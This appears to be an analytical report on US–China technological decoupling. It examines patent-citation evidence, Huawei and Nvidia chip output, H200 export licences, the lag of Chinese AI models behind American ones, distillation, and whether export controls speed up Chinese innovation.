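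The 46 per cent figure for new ideas needs particularly careful interpretation. A trivial new term counts as much as a breakthrough, and a Chinese lab that names something in a paper and then patents it adds to China's score, whether or not anyone else finds it useful. Translation could also create phrases that only Chinese authors use. Chen and Esposito checked for this with inventions that also had American patents in English, and the results barely changed, but they tested only where phrases appear, not who introduced them. The dictionary also stops in 2023, so 2025 patents cannot match ideas from the previous two years, which is a long time in AI.

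### AI inventors still cite American patents

Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, reach a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They trained a language model to recognise AI patents and found roughly 650,000 in each country between 2010 and 2023. They then measured how readily each country's inventors cite the other's patents, adjusting for how many there are to cite:

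relative reliance on US patents = (citations of US patents ÷ number of US patents) ÷ (citations of Chinese patents ÷ number of Chinese patents)

Suppose Chinese AI patents cite American patents 300 times and Chinese patents 600 times, and that there are 6 million American patents and 4 million Chinese ones to cite. That is 50 citations per million American patents and 150 per million Chinese ones, a ratio of one-third. A ratio of 1 would mean that Chinese inventors cite an American patent as readily as a Chinese one.

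Fang and colleagues find that this ratio has mostly risen since 2005, and so has the equivalent ratio for American inventors citing Chinese patents. They see little sign of decoupling. Chinese AI patents cite American work more readily than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese work less readily than other American patents do. The imbalance is greatest in algorithms and data-heavy fields and smaller in hardware. The hardware result is a little surprising given how much of the dispute is about chips, but patent citations don't measure manufacturing ability.

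The adjustment for size can overcorrect. In the example, suppose China grants another 4 million patents that nobody cites. Chinese inventors still make the same citations, but their rate of citing Chinese patents halves, and their apparent reliance on American ones doubles to two-thirds. China has granted patents very quickly, and some are probably worth very little, so this effect could explain part of the rise.

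Citations are also a noisy measure of learning, because they mainly mark the legal limits of an invention. Arts and Melluso mention a survey of American inventors in which about half of the citations to other patents reflected no flow of knowledge. Patent offices also take about two years to grant a patent, so data that end in 2023 mostly describe inventions from before the October 2022 chip controls, and the finding of "little decoupling" applies to that earlier period.

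### How both results can hold

A hypothetical Chinese patent for software that spots faults on a production line might mention neural networks and cite a recent Google patent. Chen and Esposito's method would give China much of the credit, because thousands of Chinese papers discuss neural networks. Fang and colleagues would count the Google citation as reliance on the United States. Neither count would be wrong, since the inventor could have learned the basic science in China and still have built on a particular American invention.

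The two studies also differ in whether they use papers or patents, and in whether they cover all Chinese invention or only AI. Chen and Esposito find that AI patents draw more on Chinese papers than on American ones, so AI being unusual does not fully explain the difference. The difference seems to be mainly between scientific ideas, on which Chinese researchers now publish huge numbers of papers, and specific inventions, many of which American companies still hold and Chinese companies want to use.

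"Decoupling" also tends to conflate changes in how integrated the two countries are with changes in China's relative dependence on the United States, and the two can go in opposite directions. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026) separates them with a similar citation ratio. Suppose Chinese inventors cite American patents 0.6 times as readily as Chinese ones, and American inventors cite Chinese patents 0.2 times as readily as American ones. The average of 0.4 measures integration, and the gap of 0.4 measures how much more China depends on the United States than the reverse. If the ratios become 0.7 and 0.5, integration rises to 0.6 and China's relative dependence falls to 0.2.

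Han and colleagues find that US–China technological integration rose steadily between 2000 and 2021, while China's dependence on American technology peaked around 2009 and then fell. China can therefore come to depend less on American technology without the two countries decoupling. The fall may not be permanent in every field, though. Stanford SCCEI's *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling and Dependence*, a brief on an earlier version of the research, reports that when the two countries decouple more in a field, China tends to depend more on the United States in that field a few years later.

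Joint research has declined. According to *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian think tank ASPI, collaboration on critical technologies peaked in 2019, though the United States is still China's largest research partner. A government can stop researchers from working together much more easily than it can stop them from reading each other's patents.

### What happens when the flow stops

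China's reliance on American knowledge gives the United States leverage only over things it can withhold, such as collaboration, jobs, unpublished know-how and machines. Patent offices publish patents, so Chinese engineers can go on reading them whatever Washington decides. China's reliance on American patents therefore does not quite support Fang and colleagues' inference that China has more to lose from tighter restrictions.

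The China Initiative offers evidence of how Chinese research fares when collaboration with Americans becomes harder. The US Justice Department began the programme in November 2018 to stop economic espionage, but many of its cases involved researchers who had not disclosed Chinese funding or posts, and it scared many others away from working with China. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans to those who had worked with Europeans. The first group's citations fell by 6 per cent relative to the second's. The effect was largest for the most productive researchers in fields that Americans dominated.

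Aghion and colleagues estimate very roughly that without the restrictions of 2018, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in leading journals in 2021, instead of 60,000. That is a serious loss, but the total number of Chinese papers fell by only about 4 per cent, and the number of top papers kept rising despite the lost collaboration.

Reading less American research seems to have done less harm. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) found that after 2016 the share of references in Chinese papers that were to American work fell by 4 to 7 per cent, and by 10 to 12 per cent for recent work. Researchers in China who had relied heavily on American science did not publish measurably less than those who had relied on British science. This fits with Aghion and colleagues' results better than it first appears, because Flynn and colleagues counted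 papers, while the China Initiative mainly damaged the quality of research.

The evidence on patents is mixed too. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, used cross-border patent applications as a proxy for knowledge flows and found no significant overall effect of the dispute between 2015 and 2020. The harm was limited to a few fields, mainly those close to basic science where China was not far behind. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025), in *Technological Decoupling?*, found that US sanctions reduced both the number and the quality of the targeted Chinese firms' patents, mostly because the firms worked less with American inventors. Firms that were already strong innovators suffered less, although the policy is mainly aimed at strong firms.

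### Past contribution and present leverage

The transfer of foreign knowledge clearly mattered in the past. Chinese partners picked up their joint ventures' strengths, and most of the older ideas in Chinese patents came from abroad. Its overall importance is still unknown, because the car study excludes by design most of what foreign companies might have contributed, and no one can observe how China would have developed if it had never let them in.

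Stopping the flow of foreign knowledge now would not necessarily undo its past effect. Suppose an industry got half of what it knows from foreigners, but they now supply only a tenth of what it learns each year. Cutting them off would leave that half intact. If the industry's knowledge was growing by 10 per cent a year, it would now grow by 9 per cent, and after ten years the industry would have about 9 per cent less knowledge than without the cutoff. That could still matter in a close race, but it is small compared with the original transfer.

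This is why the history of outsourcing is a weaker argument for restrictions today than it looks. Someone can believe both that Western companies made a terrible mistake in the 2000s and that restrictions can no longer undo most of the damage. The remaining leverage is probably greatest over top-level collaboration and in fields where knowledge goes out of date quickly, such as AI.

Averages can also hide dependence on a single item. The example treats every bit of knowledge as equally useful and easy to replace, but a Chinese chipmaker could find nearly all the science it needs in Chinese journals and still have no way to get the EUV machine it needs.

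## Whether chip controls have slowed Chinese AI

Chinese chipmakers cannot buy EUV machines, among other things, which limits how many AI chips China can make. Unless Chinese companies find chips elsewhere, they will have fewer of them and should build worse models. People often treat chip production, access to chips and model quality as the same thing. Those who think the controls have failed tend to point to Chinese models, which are close behind American ones, while those who think the controls work point to Chinese chips, which are further behind.

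### The chips China can make

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, published in September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares the two companies' output by counting a chip with half the arithmetic speed of an Nvidia H100 as half an H100. It estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Nvidia will therefore make about four times as many chips, which are on average six to seven times as fast. Huawei's total computing power comes to less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the upper end of the estimate.

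The lack of EUV machines explains much of the difference in quality. SMIC, which runs China's most advanced chip factories, exposes the same layer several times with older machines and fits about 113 million transistors onto a square millimetre. The TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. Huawei could compensate with bigger pieces of silicon, but a bigger piece is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei used pieces of roughly 665 square millimetres in its best chip of 2025 and roughly 400 in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. If a wafer has one fatal defect per 500 square millimetres on average, about 26 per cent of the larger pieces will have none, against 45 per cent of the smaller ones. TSMC reportedly made many of the larger pieces. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the design because it now relies on SMIC, whose process is less mature.

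The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many AI chips Chinese companies can make. They stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and that stock should run out this year. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in volume. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, about 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM and 240,000 on Chinese HBM. The other 750,000 use a slower memory instead, which is good enough when a model processes a question but slows the chip when the model generates the answer.

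Epoch AI also forecasts that Huawei's share could be around 1 per cent in 2028, counting only chips with Chinese HBM. This is not comparable with the 4 per cent figure, which includes chips with memory from any source. On the narrower measure, Huawei's share is about half a per cent in 2026, so it would double by 2028. But its output would hardly grow, from the equivalent of 880,000 H100s this year, using memory from all sources, to just under a million in 2028 using Chinese HBM alone. Nvidia's output would roughly quadruple over the same period.

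The 1 per cent figure leaves out some factors that would help China. Huawei could keep making chips with slower memory, and other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, will probably use about a third of CXMT's HBM by then. Measured by total memory bandwidth instead of computing power, Huawei's output would be about 3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028. None of this would bring China close to parity. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's output even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply it.

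McGuire reached a similar result for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025 from different assumptions about how many chips each company makes.

| Estimate | Huawei chips in 2025 | Huawei chips in 2026 | Nvidia chips in 2026 | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle | 400,000 | 1 million | 6.75 million | about 2% |
| McGuire, high | 800,000 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
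| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | under 4% |

McGuire described 800,000 chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption. It was double the highest public estimate, and the Commerce Department had said 200,000. Epoch AI has since settled on 800,000. The middle estimate was therefore probably about half the true figure, so confident statements about Chinese factories, including official ones, deserve caution. McGuire's conclusion largely holds, because doubling a very small share still leaves a small share. Jensen Huang's remark that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips may even be roughly right, but the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power.

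The two estimates are not fully independent, since both rely on the specifications that Huawei and Nvidia publish. Revenue is a rough separate check. Huawei expects to sell $12 billion of AI chips in 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centres in one quarter. If Nvidia kept up that pace for a year, Huawei's sales would be about 3 per cent of Nvidia's. Prices per unit of computing power differ, so the close match is partly luck, but if Huawei had nearly caught up, it would be earning far more.

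The controls have a clear effect at this stage. Until recently, Huawei's best chips contained silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korea. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. Huawei is unlikely to have turned to TSMC if SMIC could have made them as well and as cheaply.

### The chips China can obtain

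China has obtained far more computing power than it could have made. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of the group's research, puts China's share of the AI computing power sold since 2022 at about 10 per cent, including Chinese-made chips, and the American share at 72 per cent. Smuggled chips may make up a third of China's total. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, but those chips count towards other countries' shares.

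This is a ratio of about seven to one, much wider than the three to one in the CSIS report. CSIS compared numbers of chips, and Chinese chips are weaker, which may explain some of the difference. CSIS also argued that China needs only enough chips in one place to match the best American lab. Huawei's big data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is still far short of that. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

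The H200 licences could have changed China's supply a great deal in 2026. But the House committee's records of the roughly 880,000 approvals, dated 11 May, give little information about deliveries because they list the chips as "Approved, not shipped". EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and that AMD could sell 75,000 each to DiDi, Kuaishou and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. AMD, which gets much less attention in this dispute, therefore had at least 300,000 of the approvals, about a third.

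Few of these chips seem to have arrived. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each by mid-August. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to late October suggests somewhat more, since it would buy 80,000 chips at about $30,000 each, the price C4ADS found Chinese institutes paying. Some of those may never have reached the mainland, because most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

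Both governments kept chips out of China. By May, Washington had approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to sell there, though some of the other applications may still have been pending. Beijing then held up most of the approved chips, even though they were better than the H20, which it had refused earlier. McGuire had predicted that Beijing would accept better chips, because he thought its refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get them.

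The 880,000 approved chips are a small number for Nvidia but a large one compared with Huawei's output. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, called the H200 shipments "a rounding error" next to the size of the market, in remarks quoted in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), and for Nvidia that is about right. But an H200 does arithmetic at roughly the speed of an H100, so the approved chips had about as much computing power as everything Huawei will make this year. Full delivery would have roughly doubled Huawei's supply, while the 20,000 chips that had reached ByteDance and Tencent by August added about 2 per cent.

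The type of chip can matter as much as the number of chips. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculated that a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell family would have 12 to 17 times the H20's computing power even if Nvidia weakened it by 30 to 50 per cent, as Trump had suggested. He has not approved any Blackwell sales to China.

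The small supply of legal American chips in China in 2026 is partly a result of American controls and partly a result of Beijing's own refusals. Isolating the effect of the controls this year would require knowing how many chips Beijing would have refused anyway, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows that.

### How far behind the models are

Chinese AI models trail American models by much less than Chinese chips trail American chips. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long Chinese models take to match a score an American model has already reached. Since 2023 they have taken seven months on average, ranging from four to 14, and every model at the frontier has been American.

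DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, came out on 1 December 2025 and scored 144.6. OpenAI's small model o4-mini, released in mid-April, had nearly the same score, a lag of seven and a half months. The best American model in December was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154.0.

A US government estimate puts the lag at eight months, close to Epoch AI's average. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, reports a gap of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models. This figure comes from a public contest in which people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ratings work like those in chess, so a model rated 1,500 should beat one rated 1,460, a gap of 2.7 per cent, about 56 per cent of the time. If the organisers added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent, but the better model would win exactly as often. The percentage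 therefore has no clear meaning, but the near-even votes do show that voters only slightly prefer the better model. People asking everyday questions often cannot tell a very good model from a slightly better one, and the difference shows up more on hard problems.

A lag in months is easier to understand than a gap in points, but the same lag means a larger difference in ability when the leader is improving faster. DeepSeek-V3.2 trailed Gemini 3 Pro by a little over nine points. American labs would have needed about 11 months to gain that much at their average pace between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, but at their faster pace in 2025 they needed only seven.

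All of these figures compare publicly available models, so the true lag is longer if American labs withhold their strongest ones. The figures are also getting old, since the seven-month average covers models up to roughly the end of 2025. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* found that the gap had not changed much over time, but quoted Tang Jie, head of the Chinese lab Zhipu AI, who thought it might be "actually widening".

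### How labs with a tenth of the compute keep up

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Amodei guesses that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls fourfold each year. If so, a lab with a tenth of the compute should be about 20 months behind, but the best Chinese labs are only about seven months behind. At Amodei's rate, a seven-month lag accounts for only a 2.2-fold difference in compute, so something else has to account for the remaining factor of about 4.5.

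Chinese labs might use their chips more efficiently. They have good reason to, and DeepSeek has invented several methods that greatly reduce the compute needed. More compute also doesn't always produce a better model. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, the American company xAI used more than seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Epoch AI gives Grok 4 the lower score. But American labs look for better methods too, and they can test more of them, because labs use most of their compute for experiments. Google and OpenAI developed the basic design of today's language models, the scaling laws and the first reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore doubts that labs with little compute find new methods faster than labs with a lot.

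Talent does not obviously favour China either. McGuire estimates that China has more good engineers, but American labs can pay for the best ones. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. China's large supply of good engineers does give it plenty of people who can rebuild something once they know it is possible.

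Reproducing an invention takes fewer resources than creating it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, though DeepMind had published little about how it worked. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, several labs built their own within months. The follower skips the failed experiments, but it still has to work out the missing details and then train a model, which can take another three months, while the leader keeps advancing. The leader can also copy, especially from Chinese labs that publish their models. Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap in compute.

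That leaves distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. This saves compute because the new model can learn from finished solutions instead of finding them by trial and error. Only about 4 billion tokens, or pieces of words, were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 to other models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and a third Chinese lab, Moonshot, of distilling its Claude models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. In a statement published by the House Intelligence Committee (2026), two Republican House chairmen list distillation, smuggling and remote access as ways China is trying "to cheat and steal its way to winning".

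How well distillation works depends a lot on the test. DeepSeek distilled R1 by training several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on its answers. R1 uses 37 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) at a time, and the smallest of these Qwen models uses 1.5 billion. The smallest model scored 84 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against R1's 97. On a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, it scored 34 per cent, against R1's 72, and random guessing would get 25. A lab that distils heavily may therefore look closer to the frontier on popular tests than it does in ordinary use.

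Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed across a broad range of tasks by a factor of several, which is close to the missing factor of 4.5. The match is weak evidence, since Amodei's rate is a guess and the tenfold gap compares whole companies rather than single training runs. But distillation is the most convincing explanation so far for such a short lag. It also means that chip controls cannot achieve everything their supporters want, because a lab can distil an American model, however few chips it owns, as long as it can get enough answers from it.

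Distillation cannot put a lab in the lead, though, because another lab has to build the stronger model first. American labs can also make distillation harder by restricting who uses their best models.

### What the lag can show

Neither side can infer the effect of the controls directly from a seven-month lag, because nobody can observe what the lag would have been without them. Comparing the lag before and after the controls might help, but Epoch AI's measurements start in 2023, after the controls began in October 2022.

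France offers a rough comparison, since its companies can buy any Nvidia chip they can afford. Yet Mistral Medium 3, which France's leading AI lab released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, below the 139.3 of DeepSeek's R1 from four months earlier. A lab can be behind the Americans for reasons unrelated to export controls, so China's lag is not enough to conclude that the controls work. But France has far fewer engineers than China and much smaller technology companies, so the comparison cannot show where China would be with free access to chips.

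Money is the most important of those other reasons. McGuire points out that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, and says the main cause is that Chinese companies cannot get the chips. That is plausible, but Chinese companies also have less to spend. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Without the controls, Chinese firms would have bought more chips, but probably not seven times as many. The two causes are hard to separate, because the chip shortage may itself have reduced Chinese firms' revenue by limiting how many customers they could serve.

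A crude calculation suggests that the controls have set Chinese labs back six months, which would be nearly the entire lag. Before the controls, Nvidia got 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue from China. Since then, China has had about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If the controls caused the whole drop, they have cut China's compute by at least half, and at Amodei's rate a lab with half the compute falls six months behind. This estimate is probably too high, because rapid growth in American spending on data centres after 2022 would have reduced China's share anyway, and extra chips would partly have replaced distillation instead of adding to it. It could be too low if more chips had let Chinese labs run many more experiments and find better methods of their own.

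The public complaints from Chinese labs that Feith cites are better evidence that the shortage hurts, though they do not show how much. According to McGuire, DeepSeek repeated its complaint in a December 2025 technical paper. Its behaviour is consistent with the complaint, since SemiAnalysis found that most of DeepSeek's output came from Western hardware even after Chinese alternatives were on sale. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. American labs also complain about a lack of chips, so complaints alone do not prove that the controls are the cause.

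The lag also misses some of what the controls might achieve, because it compares only the best model on each side. A lab can train one excellent model and then have too few chips to run it for many users. That shortage would hamper an army or an economy that needs millions of copies working at once much more than it would lower a benchmark score. If Ding is right that adoption matters more than invention, this is the effect to measure, and the lag between the best models is almost no guide to it.

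Supporters of the controls also reply that it is too early to judge. For years after October 2022, Nvidia could still legally sell weakened chips to China, and Huawei was using foreign silicon and memory. Chinese labs therefore trained most of the models in Epoch AI's comparison on chips that the controls had failed to stop or did not yet cover. This argument is fair, but it also weakens any claim that the controls caused the lag in those models. It could become an excuse if supporters repeat it every year.

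Huawei's stock of foreign HBM should run out in 2026, and few H200s have reached the mainland. If chips matter as much as McGuire and Amodei think, and smuggling and foreign data centres do not make up the shortfall, Chinese models should fall further behind American ones in 2027 and 2028. If they are still about seven months behind at the end of 2028, it will be hard to argue that denying China chips does much to hold back its best models.

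## Whether restrictions speed up Chinese innovation

Chinese models might also keep up because the controls make Chinese chipmakers improve faster. China would then have fewer chips for some years and more afterwards. Castro and Huang both expect something like this.

The usual explanation, which critics of the controls apply to Huawei, is that a ban gives Chinese suppliers customers they would not otherwise have had. These customers bring money for research and report faults. If a Chinese phone maker can no longer buy an American component, its Chinese supplier's version should soon improve. The phone maker loses out, at least for a while, because it pays for a worse part.

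American tariffs take customers away from Chinese companies. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence*, found that Chinese firms more exposed to these tariffs filed fewer patents. Export controls seem to have the opposite effect on Chinese suppliers. A very preliminary draft by Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, found that Chinese suppliers' shares rose when the United States put their customers on the Entity List. The suppliers' profits and research spending also rose.

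Buyers who lose an American supplier do not always turn to a Chinese one. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) finds that exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose when the United States alone restricted sales to China. Chinese suppliers also need machines and parts, and if the same controls cut those off, they may be unable to make good products even when demand is strong.

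Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, report that Chinese firms under stricter sanctions received more state subsidies. A firm that does more research after a sanction may therefore be responding to new customers, the subsidies, or both.

### The China Rule of 2007

The best evidence comes from a much older control, the "China Rule", which BIS introduced in June 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) studies its effects. The rule required a licence for certain goods that American companies had been free to sell to China, if the seller knew or should have known that they were for military use. Many exporters could not tell which Chinese companies had military ties and avoided any sale that looked risky, so a rule aimed at the army also hit civilian firms.

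BIS's 2006 draft rule covered 77 product groups. After public comments, the bureau reviewed each product's military uses, how much of it American firms exported and whether other countries sold it. It dropped 18 groups and controlled the other 59. The 18 are a useful comparison for economists because officials nearly controlled them. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 with firms that had imported only the 18. If patenting had risen by 5 per cent in the first set of firms and 3 per cent in the second, they would have attributed the difference of two percentage points to the rule.

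The table gives the share of firms in an average year before 2007, and the change that Liu and colleagues attribute to the rule.

| Share of firms | Before 2007 | Change after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Importers buying controlled goods from the US | 27% | −18 points |
| Importers buying controlled goods from any country | 53% | −10 points |
| Importers doing any R&D | 32% | +3.6 points |
| Importers applying for any patent | 12% | +2.8 points |
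| Chinese suppliers applying for a patent related to controlled goods | 2% | +4.4 points |

Importers' R&D spending rose by 49.1 per cent relative to the comparison firms. Their patent applications rose by 41.3 per cent, or roughly one extra application a year for every ten firms. Applications related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1 per cent and other applications by 41.6 per cent, so the firms were not just trying to replace the controlled goods. Private firms accounted for most of the response. But the importers' sales fell by 3.4 per cent and their capital by 5.7 per cent.

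Patent applications related to the controlled goods rose by 361 per cent among the importers' Chinese suppliers, but from a very small base. They went from about two a year per hundred suppliers before the rule to about nine afterwards, or roughly 95 extra applications a year across all 1,321 suppliers in the study. The suppliers' other patents did not rise measurably, and neither did their R&D spending.

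Even the 95 may be too many. Liu and colleagues identified the suppliers from tax invoices, which begin only in 2014, seven years after the rule. A company that started making a controlled product because of the rule and was selling it by 2014 therefore counts as a supplier for the whole study period, while a company that tried to make one and failed may not appear at all.

The R&D figure is also less reliable than it looks. In a typical year before 2007, about two-thirds of the importers did no R&D. The study uses a formula that resembles a logarithm but accepts zeros, and when firms go from no spending to some, the result depends on the unit of money used. With a unit a thousand times smaller, the estimate of 0.395 would grow by 0.036 × ln 1,000, to about 0.64, and the same spending would show a rise of about 90 per cent (e^0.64 is about 1.9). The rise of 3.6 points in the share of firms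 doing research does not have this problem. But when Liu and colleagues matched each importer with a very similar firm, the effect on R&D spending was no longer statistically significant, though the effects on patents remained.

### What the patents leave out

A patent application shows that a company claims to have invented something, not that it can make the invention cheaply and reliably. Liu and colleagues checked whether the firms were just copying foreign technology. Chinese law bars patents on anything already known abroad, and the number of patents later granted also rose, so plain copying is an unlikely explanation.

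The study does not show that the inventions were useful or that the extra research led to lasting gains in productivity, and its data end in 2013. In a conference paper on more recent sanctions, Xiong and Chen report that patenting by Chinese high-tech firms surged, but that the economic returns were limited and so was the firms' independence from foreign suppliers.

The goods covered by the 2007 China Rule were also much easier to replace than the ones that matter most now. Before the rule, American companies could sell them to China without a licence, and some were on sale in other countries. Chinese suppliers who wanted to make them could still buy most foreign machinery. EUV machines come from a single company that relies on its own highly specialised suppliers, and since October 2022 the controls have also kept American parts and advice from Chinese toolmakers. The China Rule is therefore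 a poor guide to EUV, but it is probably a decent guide to the effects of banning goods that a competent Chinese firm could learn to make in a few years, which may well include many of the simpler tools and parts in a chip factory.

### Customers lose and suppliers gain

If the explanation about customers is right, sanctions should hurt firms that lose an input and help firms that can replace it. Han and colleagues, who used patent citations to measure China's dependence on American technology, found roughly this pattern for the Entity List. Firms in the sanctioned fields and in the downstream fields that build on them did worse. Firms upstream became more productive and produced more original inventions.

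However, "upstream" here refers to fields whose patents the sanctioned field cites, whether or not firms in those fields sell it anything. A laboratory working on battery chemistry could be upstream of a phone maker that had never been its customer. The result fits the explanation but does not show that new customers were the cause.

Cao and colleagues used the same kind of citation links and also found that patenting rose modestly upstream and fell downstream. Patenting by the listed firms themselves fell 9.9 per cent, or 14.0 per cent after adjusting for quality, but those without American partners became, if anything, slightly more likely to patent.

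Other studies, including four cited in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), find that listed firms patent more. The paper itself, for the American research organisation MITRE, examines the firms' accounts instead. It finds that listed firms on average stay in business, but that a listing cuts a firm's revenue by 58 per cent, its workforce by 33 per cent and its assets by 36 per cent, compared with similar firms.

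Han and colleagues find that, across Chinese industry, firms in fields with more decoupling file more patents but have lower profits, productivity and market value. They call this "reinventing the wheel". For example, an engineer who spends two years designing a part that was already on sale in California may well earn a patent for it, but the work leaves the company about where it was two years earlier.

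These results can vary considerably with the years and methods researchers choose. An earlier draft by Han, Jiang and Mei (2022), *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling, Innovation, and Firm Performance*, reported that firms in sanctioned sectors had risen in market value, presumably because the government supported them. The published paper instead stresses how much those firms suffered. The evidence that upstream firms gain is stronger, because two teams have found it. But one cannot simply subtract the losses from the gains, because upstream and sanctioned fields may differ greatly in size.

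### Chinese toolmakers before and after the controls

In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen doubts that controls speed up innovation among China's makers of chipmaking tools. Such an effect would be most likely there, since these companies supply the whole industry. Allen points out that China was trying to replace foreign tools long before Washington restricted them. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. The targets in a September 2015 roadmap included Chinese firms supplying half of the equipment for older processes before 2020 and building an EUV machine before 2030. The modern controls began in April 2018, when the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE.

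Allen also collected the research budgets of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. These budgets grew extremely fast from 2015 and were still growing fast after the controls, though growth has slowed somewhat since 2021. Even so, Chinese firms supplied only 9.6 per cent of the chipmaking equipment that customers in China bought in 2023, or 15 per cent by Bernstein's estimate. Almost all of the Chinese-made equipment was for older kinds of chips.

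His other argument is that China caught up in industries the United States did not control. The United States did not restrict the machines that make solar cells, and China now dominates both products. It did not restrict electric cars or batteries either. Tesla built a factory in Shanghai and worked closely with Chinese suppliers such as the battery maker CATL. Over 95 per cent of the factory's parts now come from China, and the same suppliers sell to Tesla's competitors.

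The solar and car industries show that China can catch up without export controls, but not whether controls would have sped it up or slowed it down. Allen partly grants this and warns against drawing firm conclusions from such cases in either direction. He thinks China's progress in a technology depends more on how difficult the technology is than on whether it is controlled, and that seems right. Bernstein judged in 2024 that China would probably beat its 2015 targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials.

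The research budgets are harder to interpret than Allen suggests, because their percentage growth would probably have slowed somewhat even without US restrictions. If a company raises its budget from $10 million to $20 million and later from $100 million to $150 million, its growth rate falls from 100 per cent to 50 per cent, even though the second increase is five times as large.

It is also unclear which years count as "before the controls". The memory maker YMTC began to remove American technology from its supply chain in 2019, with more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers working on it full time. No significant American control applied to YMTC then, but its managers had seen what happened to ZTE and feared the same would happen to them. Some of the growth between 2018 and 2022 may therefore have come from companies preparing for future controls.

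Fear of controls can also hurt Chinese toolmakers for a while. Chinese factories bought huge amounts of foreign equipment while they still could, and much of it was apparently still waiting to be installed in 2024. Sales by the big American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers grew faster in China than elsewhere. Factories that have stockpiled foreign machines have less need for Chinese ones, so the boost to Chinese toolmakers may come only after the stockpiles are used up.

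CSIS accepts that the controls made China's government and companies much keener to replace American tools. But motivation alone is not enough, and the later controls also made replacement harder by cutting off parts and expert help. Allen compares sales to China with selling it nuclear submarines, which it would buy and take apart while continuing to build its own. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that sales would make China stop developing its own technology. It is a weaker answer to Huang, because ByteDance, unlike a navy, would often rather buy whatever works best.

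Allen, like Bresnick, thinks that no change in American policy could now persuade China to stop pursuing technological self-sufficiency. If the shock of 2018 caused most of the speed-up in Chinese innovation, the risk of causing it was a good reason not to impose controls in the first place. That risk is a much weaker reason to lift them now, because Chinese managers would still remember what happened to ZTE.

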